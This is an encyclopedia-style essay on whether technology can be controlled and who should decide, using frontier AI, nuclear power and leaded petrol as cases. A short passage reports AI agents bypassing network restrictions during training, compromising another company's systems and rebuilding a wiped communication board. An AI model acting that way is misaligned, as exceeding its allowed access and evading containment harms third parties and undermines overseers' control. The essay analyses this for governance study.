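# Whether technology can be controlled, and who should control it

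## What control of a technology means and who can hold it

The control of technology, a subject in political theory, law and public policy, covers two linked questions: whether a society can steer a powerful technology at all, and who should have the authority to steer it. People have asked both about nuclear energy, biological weapons and genetic engineering. The main case today is frontier AI, meaning artificial intelligence systems at or near the highest level of general capability of their time. A handful of companies, usually called developers, train these systems. In September 2026 the heads of the largest developers said publicly that the technology was improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., *Who Can Say No?*, 2026).

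People use the word "control" loosely. Someone who says that a technology is out of control may mean that the off switch doesn't work, or that it works but the only people with the right to use it would lose a lot of money by doing so. An engineer might fix the first problem, but the second calls for a change in who decides.

### Control, authority and accountability

Control of a technology is the capacity of identifiable people to detect a problem with it, challenge a decision about it, and stop or change course while that still matters. This definition follows Rosenbacke and colleagues, who wrote theirs for AI but think the conditions behind it hold for other technologies too. By this definition, an auditor who can only publish a report has no control, because the people who run the technology can ignore it. If a decision is irreversible, people can control it only before it takes effect.

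Detection is an easily overlooked part of control. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) bypassed network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and tests, and compromised parts of another company's systems. OpenAI engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit about two months later, in July.

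*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Its example is a farmer who has power over his fields but goes hungry because he cannot cook. On this view, people could lose control because AI disrupted something they depend on, such as the food supply, even if no AI system took charge. They could also keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI. This definition is arguably closer to what people ultimately want, but it helps less with the question of who should decide, since it measures how well someone achieves their goals, and a dictator may achieve his very reliably. The narrower definition focuses on the decision and who makes it.

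Authority is the recognised right to make a decision that others must follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives others a reason to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them a reason to act. The standard example of theoretical authority is a doctor's diagnosis, while setting a speed limit is an exercise of practical authority. A reactor physicist has theoretical authority about reactors, but that alone doesn't show that she should decide whether a country builds them.

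The word "recognised" matters in that definition too, because a government may lack the right to rule even if people generally obey its commands because many of them think it has that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* calls such a government an effective, or de facto, authority. Authority is also limited in scope. A manager may be entitled to assign work to employees but not to order them to do something dangerous. By the same reasoning, a chief executive's right to tell her staff to build a data centre does not oblige the neighbours to tolerate it.

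An institution with authority over something often does not control it. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had expressed concern for years. It used many of those powers but never the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. Rosenbacke and colleagues take the case as a reminder that a regulator has to use its powers as well as hold them. Someone can also have control without authority. For example, a technician with the right password could halt a computing cluster that he has no right to touch.

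Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and face possible consequences if it was a bad one. The usual source is *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. He describes a relationship between an actor, such as an official or a company, and a forum, such as a parliament or a court. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face formal consequences, like a fine, or informal ones, like a ruined reputation. The forum need not punish anyone, but the possibility of consequences distinguishes accountability from simply providing information.

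By this test, transparency alone is not accountability. A developer that posts a safety report on its website informs the public, but the report does not give anyone the power to question the developer and act on its answers. Accountability is also narrower than control. Bovens points out that orders, laws and financial incentives direct people's conduct in advance, often without requiring anyone to explain what they did. Rosenbacke and colleagues include accountability in their definition of control, but there is a case for keeping the two separate, because a ruler whom nobody can remove, or a founder with most of the votes in his company, may have a great deal of control without owing anyone an explanation.

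Large organisations also create what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot work out who did what, and some of those responsible have left before the results are known. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or its head, or each person in proportion to what they did. Bovens considers the last option the fairest, but it requires the forum to find out what each person did.

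### Technical and institutional control

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, which concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should. Their three public questions for developers and their survey of fifty older mechanisms deal with institutional control. Institutional control depends on technical control, because a board's order to shut a system down achieves little if nobody can stop the system. But technical control is not enough on its own, since a system with a working off switch still needs someone willing and entitled to press it.

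The OpenAI incident involved a technical failure as well as a failure of detection. The company rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped the message board they had been communicating on. Within days of the tests restarting, the agents had built a new message board. The Boeing 737 MAX is closer to a pure institutional failure. The regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. Authorities have always been able to ground aeroplanes, but the people checking this one were not independent of the company that wanted it to fly.

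Proposals for AI safety often address only whether people can control a system or who should control it, not both. In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft code under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown. If the models comply, the code secures some technical control, but it leaves open who may order a shutdown and who is accountable for not ordering one.

### The points of intervention

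A technology broadly passes through research, development, release and use, and refusing it at one stage can have quite different effects from refusing it at another. Alongside these stages, people can also refuse to host the facilities it needs, such as reactors, laboratories and data centres.

For a frontier system, development mostly means the training run, a very large computation that sets the numerical values, called weights, on which the system's behaviour depends. Release means letting outsiders use the system, either through the developer's own service or by publishing the weights for anyone to copy. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an independent supervisor should be able to halt the start of a training run above a stated amount of computing, the release of a model above a stated level of capability, and the operation of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.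 They add that a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, many of which made it hard to avoid. Someone who can intervene only at release may therefore have little influence over the outcome.

Laws can be strong at one stage of a technology's development and use but weak or absent at another, so *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores a country's rules separately for design, for data collection, and for deployment and monitoring.

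The stages also differ in how easily outsiders can monitor them. Training involves a few large, identifiable customers who commit to long computing jobs, so a company that rents out computers can know who they are. Use involves a great many small requests, many of them generated by other programs. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI systems once they are in use, notes that customers are harder to check at this stage and that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. Monitoring is harder still when a model's weights are published, because anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and rules that work through the big cloud companies will miss much of the use. Release is probably the last point at which a single refusal can affect every copy of such a model.

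### Who decides, and at what level

Control of a technology takes four broad forms, which differ in who decides. Under democratic control, citizens decide, either directly or through representatives they can remove. Under technocratic control, experts appointed for their knowledge decide. Under authoritarian control, the decision belongs to rulers whom the governed cannot remove or freely criticise. Under private control, it belongs to the owners and managers of the company that builds the technology. Actual arrangements usually mix these forms. For example, an elected parliament may set up an expert agency, which then licenses a private firm.

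A separate question is whether the decision is made at the level of a town, a state, a nation or the world. Control is central when one body decides for everyone, and local when many bodies each decide for their own area. The terms are relative, since an American state is local compared with the federal government and central compared with a town. Answering this question does not answer the other, because there are clear counterexamples both to the idea that central control is remote and high-handed and to the idea that local control is close to the people.

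Austria is an example of central control that was democratic, because its citizens decided whether a nuclear power station would open. Work on the plant, at Zwentendorf, began in 1971 and cost several billion schillings. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, wanted to switch it on, but he called a referendum after failing to get enough opposition members of parliament to share the decision. The vote was not only about nuclear power, since Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave the opposition party an extra reason to campaign against the plant. On 5 November 1978, 50.47 per cent voted against opening it, on a turnout of 64 per cent, according to *1974–1978*, an account by hdgö, Austria's museum of contemporary history. That one vote settled the matter for the whole country, and the finished plant never went into operation, according to hdgö's *Preventing the Nuclear Power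 Plant*.

The Salt River Project, a public utility serving much of the Phoenix area in Arizona, is an example of local control that is not democratic. It grew out of an irrigation scheme run by farmers, and by 1981 its power and water district covered almost half the state's population and sold electricity to hundreds of thousands of people. Only landowners could vote for its directors, and for most seats their votes were weighted by acreage. Residents with little or no land sued, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the system by five votes to four in *Ball v. James* (1981). The majority reasoned that the district's original purpose, water, was narrow, that selling electricity was incidental to it, and that landowners bore special burdens, such as liens on their property.

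Voting by acreage still applied to most of the district's board seats in 2025, when the board set electricity rates and energy policy affecting 1.1 million customers, Axios reported in *Turning Point Action turns focus to SRP board election* (2025). Those decisions now affect AI too, because Phoenix is a centre of data-centre building. In the April 2026 election, candidates who favoured renewable energy won a majority of the board. Incumbents backed by construction firms and data-centre developers kept the presidency and vice-presidency, which control what the board votes on, according to the Associated Press' *Renewable energy advocates make gains in fight* (2026). The board's elections are contested, but they look less democratic than a town election and more like a shareholders' meeting, because tenants who pay electricity bills have no vote and, for most seats, landowners with more land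 have more voting power.

The geographer Purcell (2006), in *Urban Democracy and the Local Trap*, coined the term "local trap" for the mistake of assuming that the local scale is preferable to others. He argues that localising "can produce greater democracy or not", depending on whom it empowers (quoted in Barnett, *Local Government and the Local Trap*). The argument applies equally to the assumption that the national or global scale is better.

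### A worked example: one training run, five refusals

Suppose a developer plans to build a data centre on the edge of a mid-sized town and train its next frontier system there. It needs a large new connection to the electricity grid and chips from a manufacturer abroad, and it hopes to sell the finished system in many countries. At least five bodies might be able to refuse part of this plan, though their exact powers depend on local law.

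| Who could say no | What the refusal would stop | What could go on regardless | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town council | Building on this site | The same run at another site | The town's voters |
| Grid operator | The connection, and so full operation on grid power | A run on the company's own generators, or elsewhere | Depending on the place, a regulator, owners or voters |
| Company board | The run itself, or the later release | Runs by every other developer | Mainly shareholders |
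| National government | If the law gives it the power, such runs or releases by any company in the country | Runs abroad | Voters in a democracy; in an authoritarian state, nobody who can remove it |
| Foreign government | Export of the chips, or sale of the system in its own market | Training on other chips, and sale elsewhere | Its own public, if anyone, and not the town's |

The council and the grid operator can influence where the facility is built. They can delay the developer by a year or more, which matters in a race, but they have no say over what the system will be able to do. Towns that vote on data centres are in the same position. The board is the only body on the list that can ordinarily stop this particular run wherever it takes place, but it has no authority over other companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise argue that companies and countries can slow themselves but not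 one another.

Several parties could refuse, but their refusals do not by themselves amount to control, because someone must also detect the problem. The council would decide first, perhaps years before the system existed, and would know about water, noise and electricity bills. The board would have test results before release, but it would also have the most money at stake in going ahead. A foreign government deciding whether to admit the system to its market could know more than the council, since it would have a working system to examine. But training would be over by then, and if the developer had published the weights, copies might already be running inside that government's borders.

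## Theory: can technological change be steered?

A refusal by a town council or a company board matters little if the technology will arrive anyway in much the same form. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Few people call themselves determinists, and people use the word mostly to criticize others, but several serious writers have argued for something close to this view.

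### The case that technology escapes control

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and theologian, made perhaps the most pessimistic argument in *La Technique* (1954), which appeared in English as *The Technological Society*. He used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt because reasoning or calculation has shown it to be the most efficient, including accounting, advertising and police work as well as machines. Once a calculation favours one method, choosing another seems irrational, and Ellul thought that people then merely accept the result. A factory owner who keeps the slower method loses business, and an official who keeps it has to justify herself. New methods also cause problems, such as traffic jams, which people try to solve with more methods. Ellul concluded that technique had become autonomous, meaning that moral and political judgement no longer directed it.

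Ellul's argument depends heavily on the word "efficient", which means little until someone decides which costs to count. The power station that is cheapest for its owner may be expensive for the people who live downwind. Whose costs to count is a political choice that a calculation of efficiency cannot settle.

The American economist Heilbroner (1967) made a narrower argument that is easier to test in *Do Machines Make History?* He proposed that technologies of production follow a roughly fixed sequence, so no society can reach the steam mill before the hand mill, or nuclear power before electricity. He offered three pieces of evidence: different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, most advances are small steps, and scientists can predict in broad terms what will be possible decades ahead. He explained the sequence by noting that inventors can only use what people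 already know, and an industry can only build what its suppliers can make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton understood the steam engine but struggled to get a piston that fitted its cylinder, and a steam engine industry couldn't develop until metalworking improved.

Heilbroner then asked how a technology affects the society that uses it. A steam mill needs workers who come to one site and work while the machine is running, and managers to supervise them. He did not think the technology also determined who owned the mill, since the Soviet Union had much the same machinery as the capitalist countries. He called his position a "soft determinism", borrowing the phrase from William James.

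Even for this soft form, the evidence mostly concerns the order in which technologies become possible, and much less which of them people will adopt. Heilbroner himself described how manufacture with interchangeable parts began in France, and then independently in England, but failed to take hold in either country for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Austria was able to run the Zwentendorf reactor, but its voters kept it switched off.

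Heilbroner also limited his claim mainly to the period since about 1700. He thought technology had looked like an outside force in that period because markets had sped up invention while the agencies for guiding it were "still rudimentary". If he was right, better agencies could make determinism less true.

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, was more interested in how people lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977) he described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. An agency that has finished the project it was set up for may look for another to keep its engineers busy. Winner also argued that in a very complex system nobody understands the whole or can answer for it, which resembles Bovens's problem of many hands. He compared technology to legislation, since a city laid out for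 cars more or less obliges its residents to own one, as a law might, but without debate in a parliament. Winner was not a fatalist, and suggested that people should sometimes take a technology out of use on purpose to find out what had come to depend on it.

### Which of these claims are strong

The political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted such arguments into three kinds in an essay for *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994). In normative accounts, such as Ellul's, people have let efficiency crowd out their other standards. In nomological accounts, of which Heilbroner's is the usual example, something like a law of nature links technological causes to social effects, so only one course is possible. In unintended-consequences accounts, such as Winner's, technologies have effects that nobody planned.

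Bimber argued that only the nomological account should be called determinism. If people have come to value efficiency above everything else, that is a fact about their culture, which can change. If they failed to foresee an effect, they may still be able to respond once they see it. He also thought the nomological account implausible as a theory of history. So the claim that would rule out steering altogether has the weakest support. Hardly anyone disputes that technologies have unplanned effects, but that leaves plenty of room for control. Bimber's classification does not settle whether people can steer technology in practice, however, because they may have a choice in principle and still find every option but one ruinous.

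The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker challenged the idea that technology develops along a single track by studying the bicycle. In the 1870s the standard machine had a huge front wheel. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and a little dangerous, while many women and older men thought it unsafe, so these groups in effect wanted different machines. Inventors produced many designs over the next two decades. The air-filled tyre was first meant to reduce vibration, which racing cyclists did not much mind, and they accepted it only when it proved faster. The low bicycle with two equal wheels seems the obvious design only in hindsight. Pinch and Bijker called their approach the social construction of technology. *Critical Constructivism* draws the political conclusion that if alternative designs exist, nobody can defend one of them simply by saying that technology requires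 it.

The history of the bicycle shows that people had choices about its design before one design became standard. It is weaker evidence that they could have refused bicycles altogether, or that people can redesign a technology once much of the economy relies on it. Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, proposed the idea of technological momentum to explain why timing matters. A young system is fairly easy to shape, but it becomes harder to redirect as it acquires trained staff, specialised machinery, large buildings and an organisation whose members' careers depend on it.

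One of Hughes's examples was the German chemical company BASF, whose engineers learned before the First World War to make ammonia with hydrogen under high pressure. They later applied the same skills to methanol and then to petrol made from coal. When cheap oil made the petrol unprofitable, the company, by then part of the conglomerate IG Farben, had committed too many people and too much plant to give up petrol production easily. In 1933 it accepted a contract from the Nazi government that guaranteed a market for the fuel. The contract was not inevitable, but after twenty years of earlier decisions it was very tempting.

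Competition may narrow the choices further. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, argued in 2015 that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending on the scale. A historian who studies a single invention over ten years will find that arguments and accidents shaped it. Over centuries and across many countries, outcomes look more alike, which Dafoe attributes to selection. A state that declines a weapon risks defeat if its rivals adopt it, and a firm that declines a cheaper process risks bankruptcy if its competitors use it. The survivors are mostly those that adopted the technology, even if each had a choice and some disliked it.

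Japan is a plausible illustration. For two centuries its rulers faced no serious foreign threat and let their gunmaking fall far behind Europe's, though historians disagree about how far the country gave up guns. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rebuilt its armed forces on Western lines within a few decades.

The example also suggests that selection is weak when no rival is within reach, since Japan's rulers could then safely neglect a useful weapon. People can also choose freely among technologies that work about equally well, and rivals can sometimes agree to give up a weapon together, as some arms-control treaties show. Dafoe's argument is therefore strongest where a technology gives a large advantage, rivals are close, and no agreement binds them.

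Dotson (2015) treats the belief that a technology is unavoidable as a barrier to democratic control. Citizens who are sure that a technology is coming have little reason to oppose it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even without rivals, a society that wants to steer a technology has a problem of timing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people do not know enough about its effects to know what to change. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent", Collingridge writes, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted what millions of them would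 do to the air. Now everyone knows about the pollution, but people have arranged their homes and jobs around driving.

Collingridge attributed the delay to "entrenchment", in which other technologies adapt to the new one, so that changing it means changing them as well. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) points out that he also described obstacles that later writers tend to neglect. Competitors may all race to improve one design and stop looking at others. Experts who work for an industry may defend its technology against criticism. Energy planners may fall into what he called the "hedging circle". They assume high demand to be on the safe side and build large power stations. Customers then get used to plentiful electricity, and the rise in demand seems to prove the forecast right.

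Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He advised people to accept that they would make mistakes and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover quickly and cheaply that it was wrong, if the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and if the remedy is fast and inexpensive. These criteria favour several small plants over a single very large one, low fixed costs over high ones, and keeping a second technology available in case the first works poorly. This approach usually costs more at the start because small plants lack economies of scale.

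Croy objects that the advice still requires forecasting. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring or correcting it, and so they couldn't have known which design was cheapest to reverse. Reversibility also costs money, and a developer has to know roughly how bad the mistakes might be before deciding how much to spend on it. Croy thinks most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that people should make sure at least some of the options under development are easy to correct. This seems right, and it means the dilemma is a matter of degree.

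### A worked case: lead in petrol

Lead in petrol was one of Collingridge's own cases. In the early 1920s car makers wanted to stop engine knock, badly timed burning of fuel that wastes power and can damage the engine. General Motors researchers first tried a lead additive in 1921. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, they knew of other additives but thought they could make more money from lead. According to Kovarik in *ETHYL*, one alternative, ethanol, worked about as well in the engine, but it took a pint and a half per gallon to match three grams of the lead compound.

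The United States settled on leaded petrol in 1925 even though people knew that lead was poisonous. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts that Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had told a conference that lead was as serious a threat to public health as infectious disease, and had predicted that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that people would be slow to notice the poisoning.

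For decades afterwards, the scientist Robert Kehoe dominated research on the subject, and Genus and Stirling note that his findings led to a mistaken safety threshold. Collingridge called this kind of dominance the "Kehoe problem". Kehoe had studied workers in the lead industry and concluded that lead did harm only above 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood, levels at which doctors could see symptoms. He also found up to 15 micrograms in rural Mexicans who lived far from any industrial source. He took that level to be natural and therefore safe, and British city dwellers, at 10 to 25, were not far above it. Another scientist, Patterson, argued that the natural level might be as low as 0.2, which would mean that the ordinary city dweller carried at least fifty times the natural amount. These figures come from McEvoy's 1979 doctoral thesis, *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for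 Environmental Lead*, which Collingridge supervised.

Meanwhile engineers had designed engines around the additive. In 1970 the trade magazine Commercial Motor told a reader that an engine already at its limit would need a lower compression ratio to run on lead-free fuel of the same basic quality, and would then lose power and burn more fuel. Refineries had adapted too, so a government that wanted to remove the lead had to consider fuel and engines together.

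McEvoy took it as established that petrol accounted for over 90 per cent of the lead in the air, but he considered the evidence of harm at ordinary levels inconclusive. Since he could not value the benefit of removing the lead, he compared the remedies by their cost per microgram of lead removed from people's blood. A government could then decide whether the cheapest remedy was worth paying for as insurance. In the same year, the researcher Herbert Needleman began publishing results from thousands of children's milk teeth. According to Mike Sutton, the more exposed children scored four IQ points lower on average, and the lead industry asked Congress to drop or delay planned legislation.

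By then the United States had already begun to remove the lead, partly because it ruins catalytic converters, which most new cars had from 1975 to clean their exhaust. The government therefore required filling stations to sell unleaded fuel. As drivers replaced their old cars, the market for leaded petrol shrank. Ethyl, the original brand, stayed on sale until 1986, about sixty years after Henderson's warning.

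The later part of this history fits Collingridge's account of entrenchment very well. The beginning fits less well, because at least one prominent expert foresaw the danger and there was an alternative. The missing safeguards seem to have been a public body with the power to demand proof of safety before anyone sold the fuel, and researchers who did not depend on the industry. The case also partly answers Croy's objection. Henderson could not have known how many children lead would harm, but he predicted that the harm would be hard to notice, and by Collingridge's test that was already a reason to prefer another additive.

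### A race between two developers

Competition is part of both Dafoe's argument and Collingridge's. A simple game shows how it can keep people from slowing down even when they would all prefer to. Suppose two developers each decide whether to pause or continue work on a risky system. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3. If one continues alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both continue, each gets 1, because they split the market and share the danger.

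| What the rival does | Payoff from pausing | Payoff from continuing | Payoff from continuing, after a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Continues | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Without a penalty, each developer gets one more point by continuing, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by pausing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither developer is greedy or mistaken about the risk, and either could truthfully say that it cannot slow down alone.

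If someone reliably imposes a penalty of 2 on whoever continues, pausing becomes better whatever the rival does. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, and if the threat works, nobody is penalized. But the penalty has to apply to both developers. If it applies to only one, that developer pauses and gets 0, while its rival continues and gets 4. People worry that strict rules in one country would have this effect when the rival is in another.

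The game assumes that the enforcer always knows who continued. If inspectors sometimes miss violators, a penalty of 2 deters only when the chance of detection is above one half. If the chance is one in four, the penalty must exceed 4. With many developers, there are more sites to inspect, and if even one refuses to pause, the others may decide that pausing is pointless.

The payoffs are also much less certain in reality, and small changes in them can produce a different game. Suppose both developers came to think that racing would probably end in disaster, and valued that outcome at −1 rather than 1. A developer whose rival was continuing would then do better to pause. If they instead valued a joint pause at 5, each would want to pause as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Evidence about how dangerous a technology is can therefore affect whether developers pause, even when nobody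 can impose a penalty.

Finally, the two developers make this choice only once. If they expected to face it many times, each could pause for as long as the other did and threaten to resume development permanently if the other broke the pause. With these payoffs, the threat works if each developer values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. Such a threat would not help much in a race that the first winner could end.

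### A race model with safety levels

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own system succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Here *e* is the level of enmity between teams, from 0 (a team does not care who wins) to 1 (a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

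Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny *ε*, its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and if *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

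With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is one half. It falls to zero if the teams halve their enmity, and rises to four fifths if there are five teams at full enmity.

More surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. In the same case of two teams with full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if each team knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows its rival's. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a particular reason to cut corners. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, having more teams makes the winner less likely to be a weak one taking risks.

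Armstrong and his colleagues therefore reach a less bleak result than the two-developer game. Teams can choose complete safety without being forced to, if cutting corners gains them little or they do not much mind losing. They suggest remedies such as merging teams, building trust, and favouring lines of research in which recklessness brings little advantage. But the model is very simplified. It assumes that one winner takes everything and that only the winner's precautions matter. Full enmity is also probably rare among real companies.

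The model's result about information concerns what teams know about capability, so it does not necessarily count against the inspections that a verified pause would need. An inspector could, at least in principle, report whether a developer is keeping to an agreement without revealing how good its system is. Armstrong and colleagues also note that complete secrecy can get in the way of trust.

### The conditions for steering

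Societies have controlled many technological risks better than a strict reading of Collingridge would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of about forty years of experience with mainly environmental and safety risks, explains the differences by separating what people know about a risk from their ability to act on it.

New technologies have tended to be controllable when they caused harm in familiar ways. A novel factory process, for example, may still emit a known pollutant. Regulators usually acted late, and millions of polluting cars were on the road before they did, but they largely caught up. Late regulation is adequate only if the harm can be reversed, and banning lead additives does not undo the damage lead has already done to a child's development.

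Control has also worked for some systems whose accidents are very hard to predict, including nuclear power, which Collingridge thought showed his dilemma most clearly. The only large failure of a commercial reactor in the United States, at Three Mile Island in 1979, exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. The review credits this record to backup systems, a small number of plants, competent operators, and wide agreement that the danger needed controlling. This qualifies Collingridge's preference for small units, because although a large plant is expensive to abandon, inspectors can watch a hundred large plants more easily than a hundred thousand small ones.

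A society can partly make up for poor knowledge with a strong capacity to act, and vice versa. The hard cases are those where both are poor. The review's examples are newly discovered ways of doing harm, risks that depend mainly on how people respond to a technology, and broad, loosely defined capabilities. Widely used frontier AI has all of these features. Training is more like running the reactors, since it happens at a few expensive sites, although nobody has decades of operating experience with it.

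When several rivals could build the same technology, good knowledge and a capable domestic regulator may not be enough to steer it. Steering then requires a rule that covers every rival able to gain by ignoring it, and inspectors who catch violators often enough to cancel that gain. Without such a rule, rivals are most likely to hold back if being ahead is worth little, if they do not greatly fear each other's success, or if they all believe the race would ruin them too.

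## Theory: should the public, experts or a strong state decide?

Someone still has to write a rule that binds every rival and decide how much risk it should allow. In the *Republic*, Plato argued that people with special knowledge should rule, and he compared the state to a ship, which nobody sensible would let the crew steer by vote. The comparison is persuasive as long as everyone on board agrees where to go. A captain knows better than the passengers how to reach a port, but not whether they should want to go there. Decisions about technology usually involve both how to reach a goal and whether to pursue it, and the two questions are hard to separate.

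### The case for experts

The American journalist Walter Lippmann set out the modern case for experts in *Public Opinion* (1922). He argued that the world is too big and changes too fast for people to know it directly, so they act on simplified pictures of it, which they get largely from newspapers. He wanted officials to rely instead on bureaus of experts who would collect and check the facts. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he added that nobody could keep up with every public question, and admitted that he couldn't, although following public affairs was his job. He thought the public could usefully support or oppose the people in charge when something went wrong, but could not tell them how to do their work.

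This argument is especially convincing for technology. A voter would need years of study to judge a reactor's cooling system, and she has little reason to make the effort because a single vote almost never changes a result.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the American philosopher Jason Brennan argues that voters' ignorance is a moral objection to democracy. A defendant convicted by jurors who ignored the evidence would have a serious complaint. Brennan thinks citizens have the same complaint against an ignorant electorate, because the state forces the electorate's choices on everybody. He suggests experimenting with epistocracy, which means giving more political power to people who know more. A country might give extra votes to those who pass a test, or let a council of experts veto laws. In another of his options, everyone would vote and take a test of basic facts, and the government would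 then estimate statistically what the same public would have chosen if well informed.

The American philosopher John Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but thought his remedy would make experts worse at their jobs. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he observed that a shoemaker may know best how to mend a shoe, but the person wearing it knows where it pinches. He argued that experts who stop hearing from the public become a class with interests of its own. Dewey therefore wanted better public discussion, in which citizens would judge what the experts' knowledge meant for their lives without having to master it themselves. Panels of citizens who question experts are one later attempt at this.

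Dewey's shoe comparison is less helpful when nobody can feel the harm, as with lead in petrol. People needed scientists to detect that harm, and for decades Robert Kehoe, the leading scientist in the field, misjudged it. So the public depends on experts more than Dewey's example suggests, but it also needs a way to find out when they are wrong.

Another difficulty with Brennan's proposals is that someone has to write the test. Whoever wrote it would have a great deal of power, and the people who passed would probably be richer and better educated than average. Brennan replies that voters mostly don't vote out of narrow self-interest. The philosopher David Estlund raised a more basic objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008), that being right about something does not give a person the right to rule others. Brennan agrees, and claims only that incompetence takes that right away. But someone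 would still have to judge who is incompetent, and people who disagree about politics will also disagree about that.

### Dahl's argument against guardians

The American political scientist Dahl (1985) gives the fullest answer to the case for experts in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he delivered in Chile under military rule and based on his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*. He used "guardianship" to mean permanent rule by a specially qualified minority. He chose nuclear weapons because they seemed to be the best case for it, since few subjects are as complicated and none has such large consequences.

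A true guardian would need to understand what is morally right, know how the world works, and reliably want the public good. Dahl began with morality, because the main decisions about nuclear weapons are partly moral. Is it acceptable to risk a nuclear war to prevent one? Which targets may a country aim at, if even a strike on military bases would kill millions of civilians? When would it be better to surrender? A physicist or a general has no special training in such questions, and Dahl suspected that working on the weapons every day might dull a person's moral sense.

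Dahl thought no one could learn both the ethics and the physics, at least not across the whole of government, because experts become experts by concentrating on one subject. He proposed testing anyone who claimed to have a general science of ruling by asking them to explain their policies in a dozen fields and having specialists in each field mark the answers.

Technical advice also depends on assumptions that are not very technical. American planners decided to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Critics said the Soviet Union would do the same, and it did, which made arms control harder. By the time of Dahl's lecture, the Pentagon was suggesting both sides go back to single warheads. The critics had better common sense about how a rival would react, though they knew no more about missiles than the planners did.

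Dahl's most original point is that more expertise would not settle some disagreements about risk. He imagined a choice between two strategies. One is more likely to prevent war, but if it fails, almost everyone in the country dies. The other is less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. Suppose, to add some numbers, that the chance of war is 5 per cent under the first strategy and 20 per cent under the second. The expected loss is then about 5 per cent of the population under either strategy. Two experts could accept all these figures and still disagree, because one cares most that the country survives and the other that there is no war.

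In practice the probabilities would be guesses too. Dahl also cited experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people chose between a programme certain to save 200 of 600 patients and one with a one-third chance of saving them all. Most chose the certain programme. When the experimenters worded the same options differently, most people switched, and sophisticated participants were as inconsistent as everyone else.

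That finding gives no reason to think that voters handle risk well. Dahl showed that experts have no special moral competence, but this doesn't show that the public has enough. Shaveko presses this objection in *The democracy and substantive justice*, questioning universal suffrage on the grounds that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. Dahl himself, in a 1953 essay quoted by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2016), called it a plain fact that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" for atomic energy policy.

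Dahl's answer to people like Shaveko depends less on anyone's competence than on what happens when rulers are bad. Nobody has found a dependable way to choose guardians or dismiss bad ones, and their subjects could remove them only by revolution. Dahl thought a flawed democracy was a misfortune but far better than a flawed dictatorship, so a cautious person should prefer democracy even without much faith in voters.

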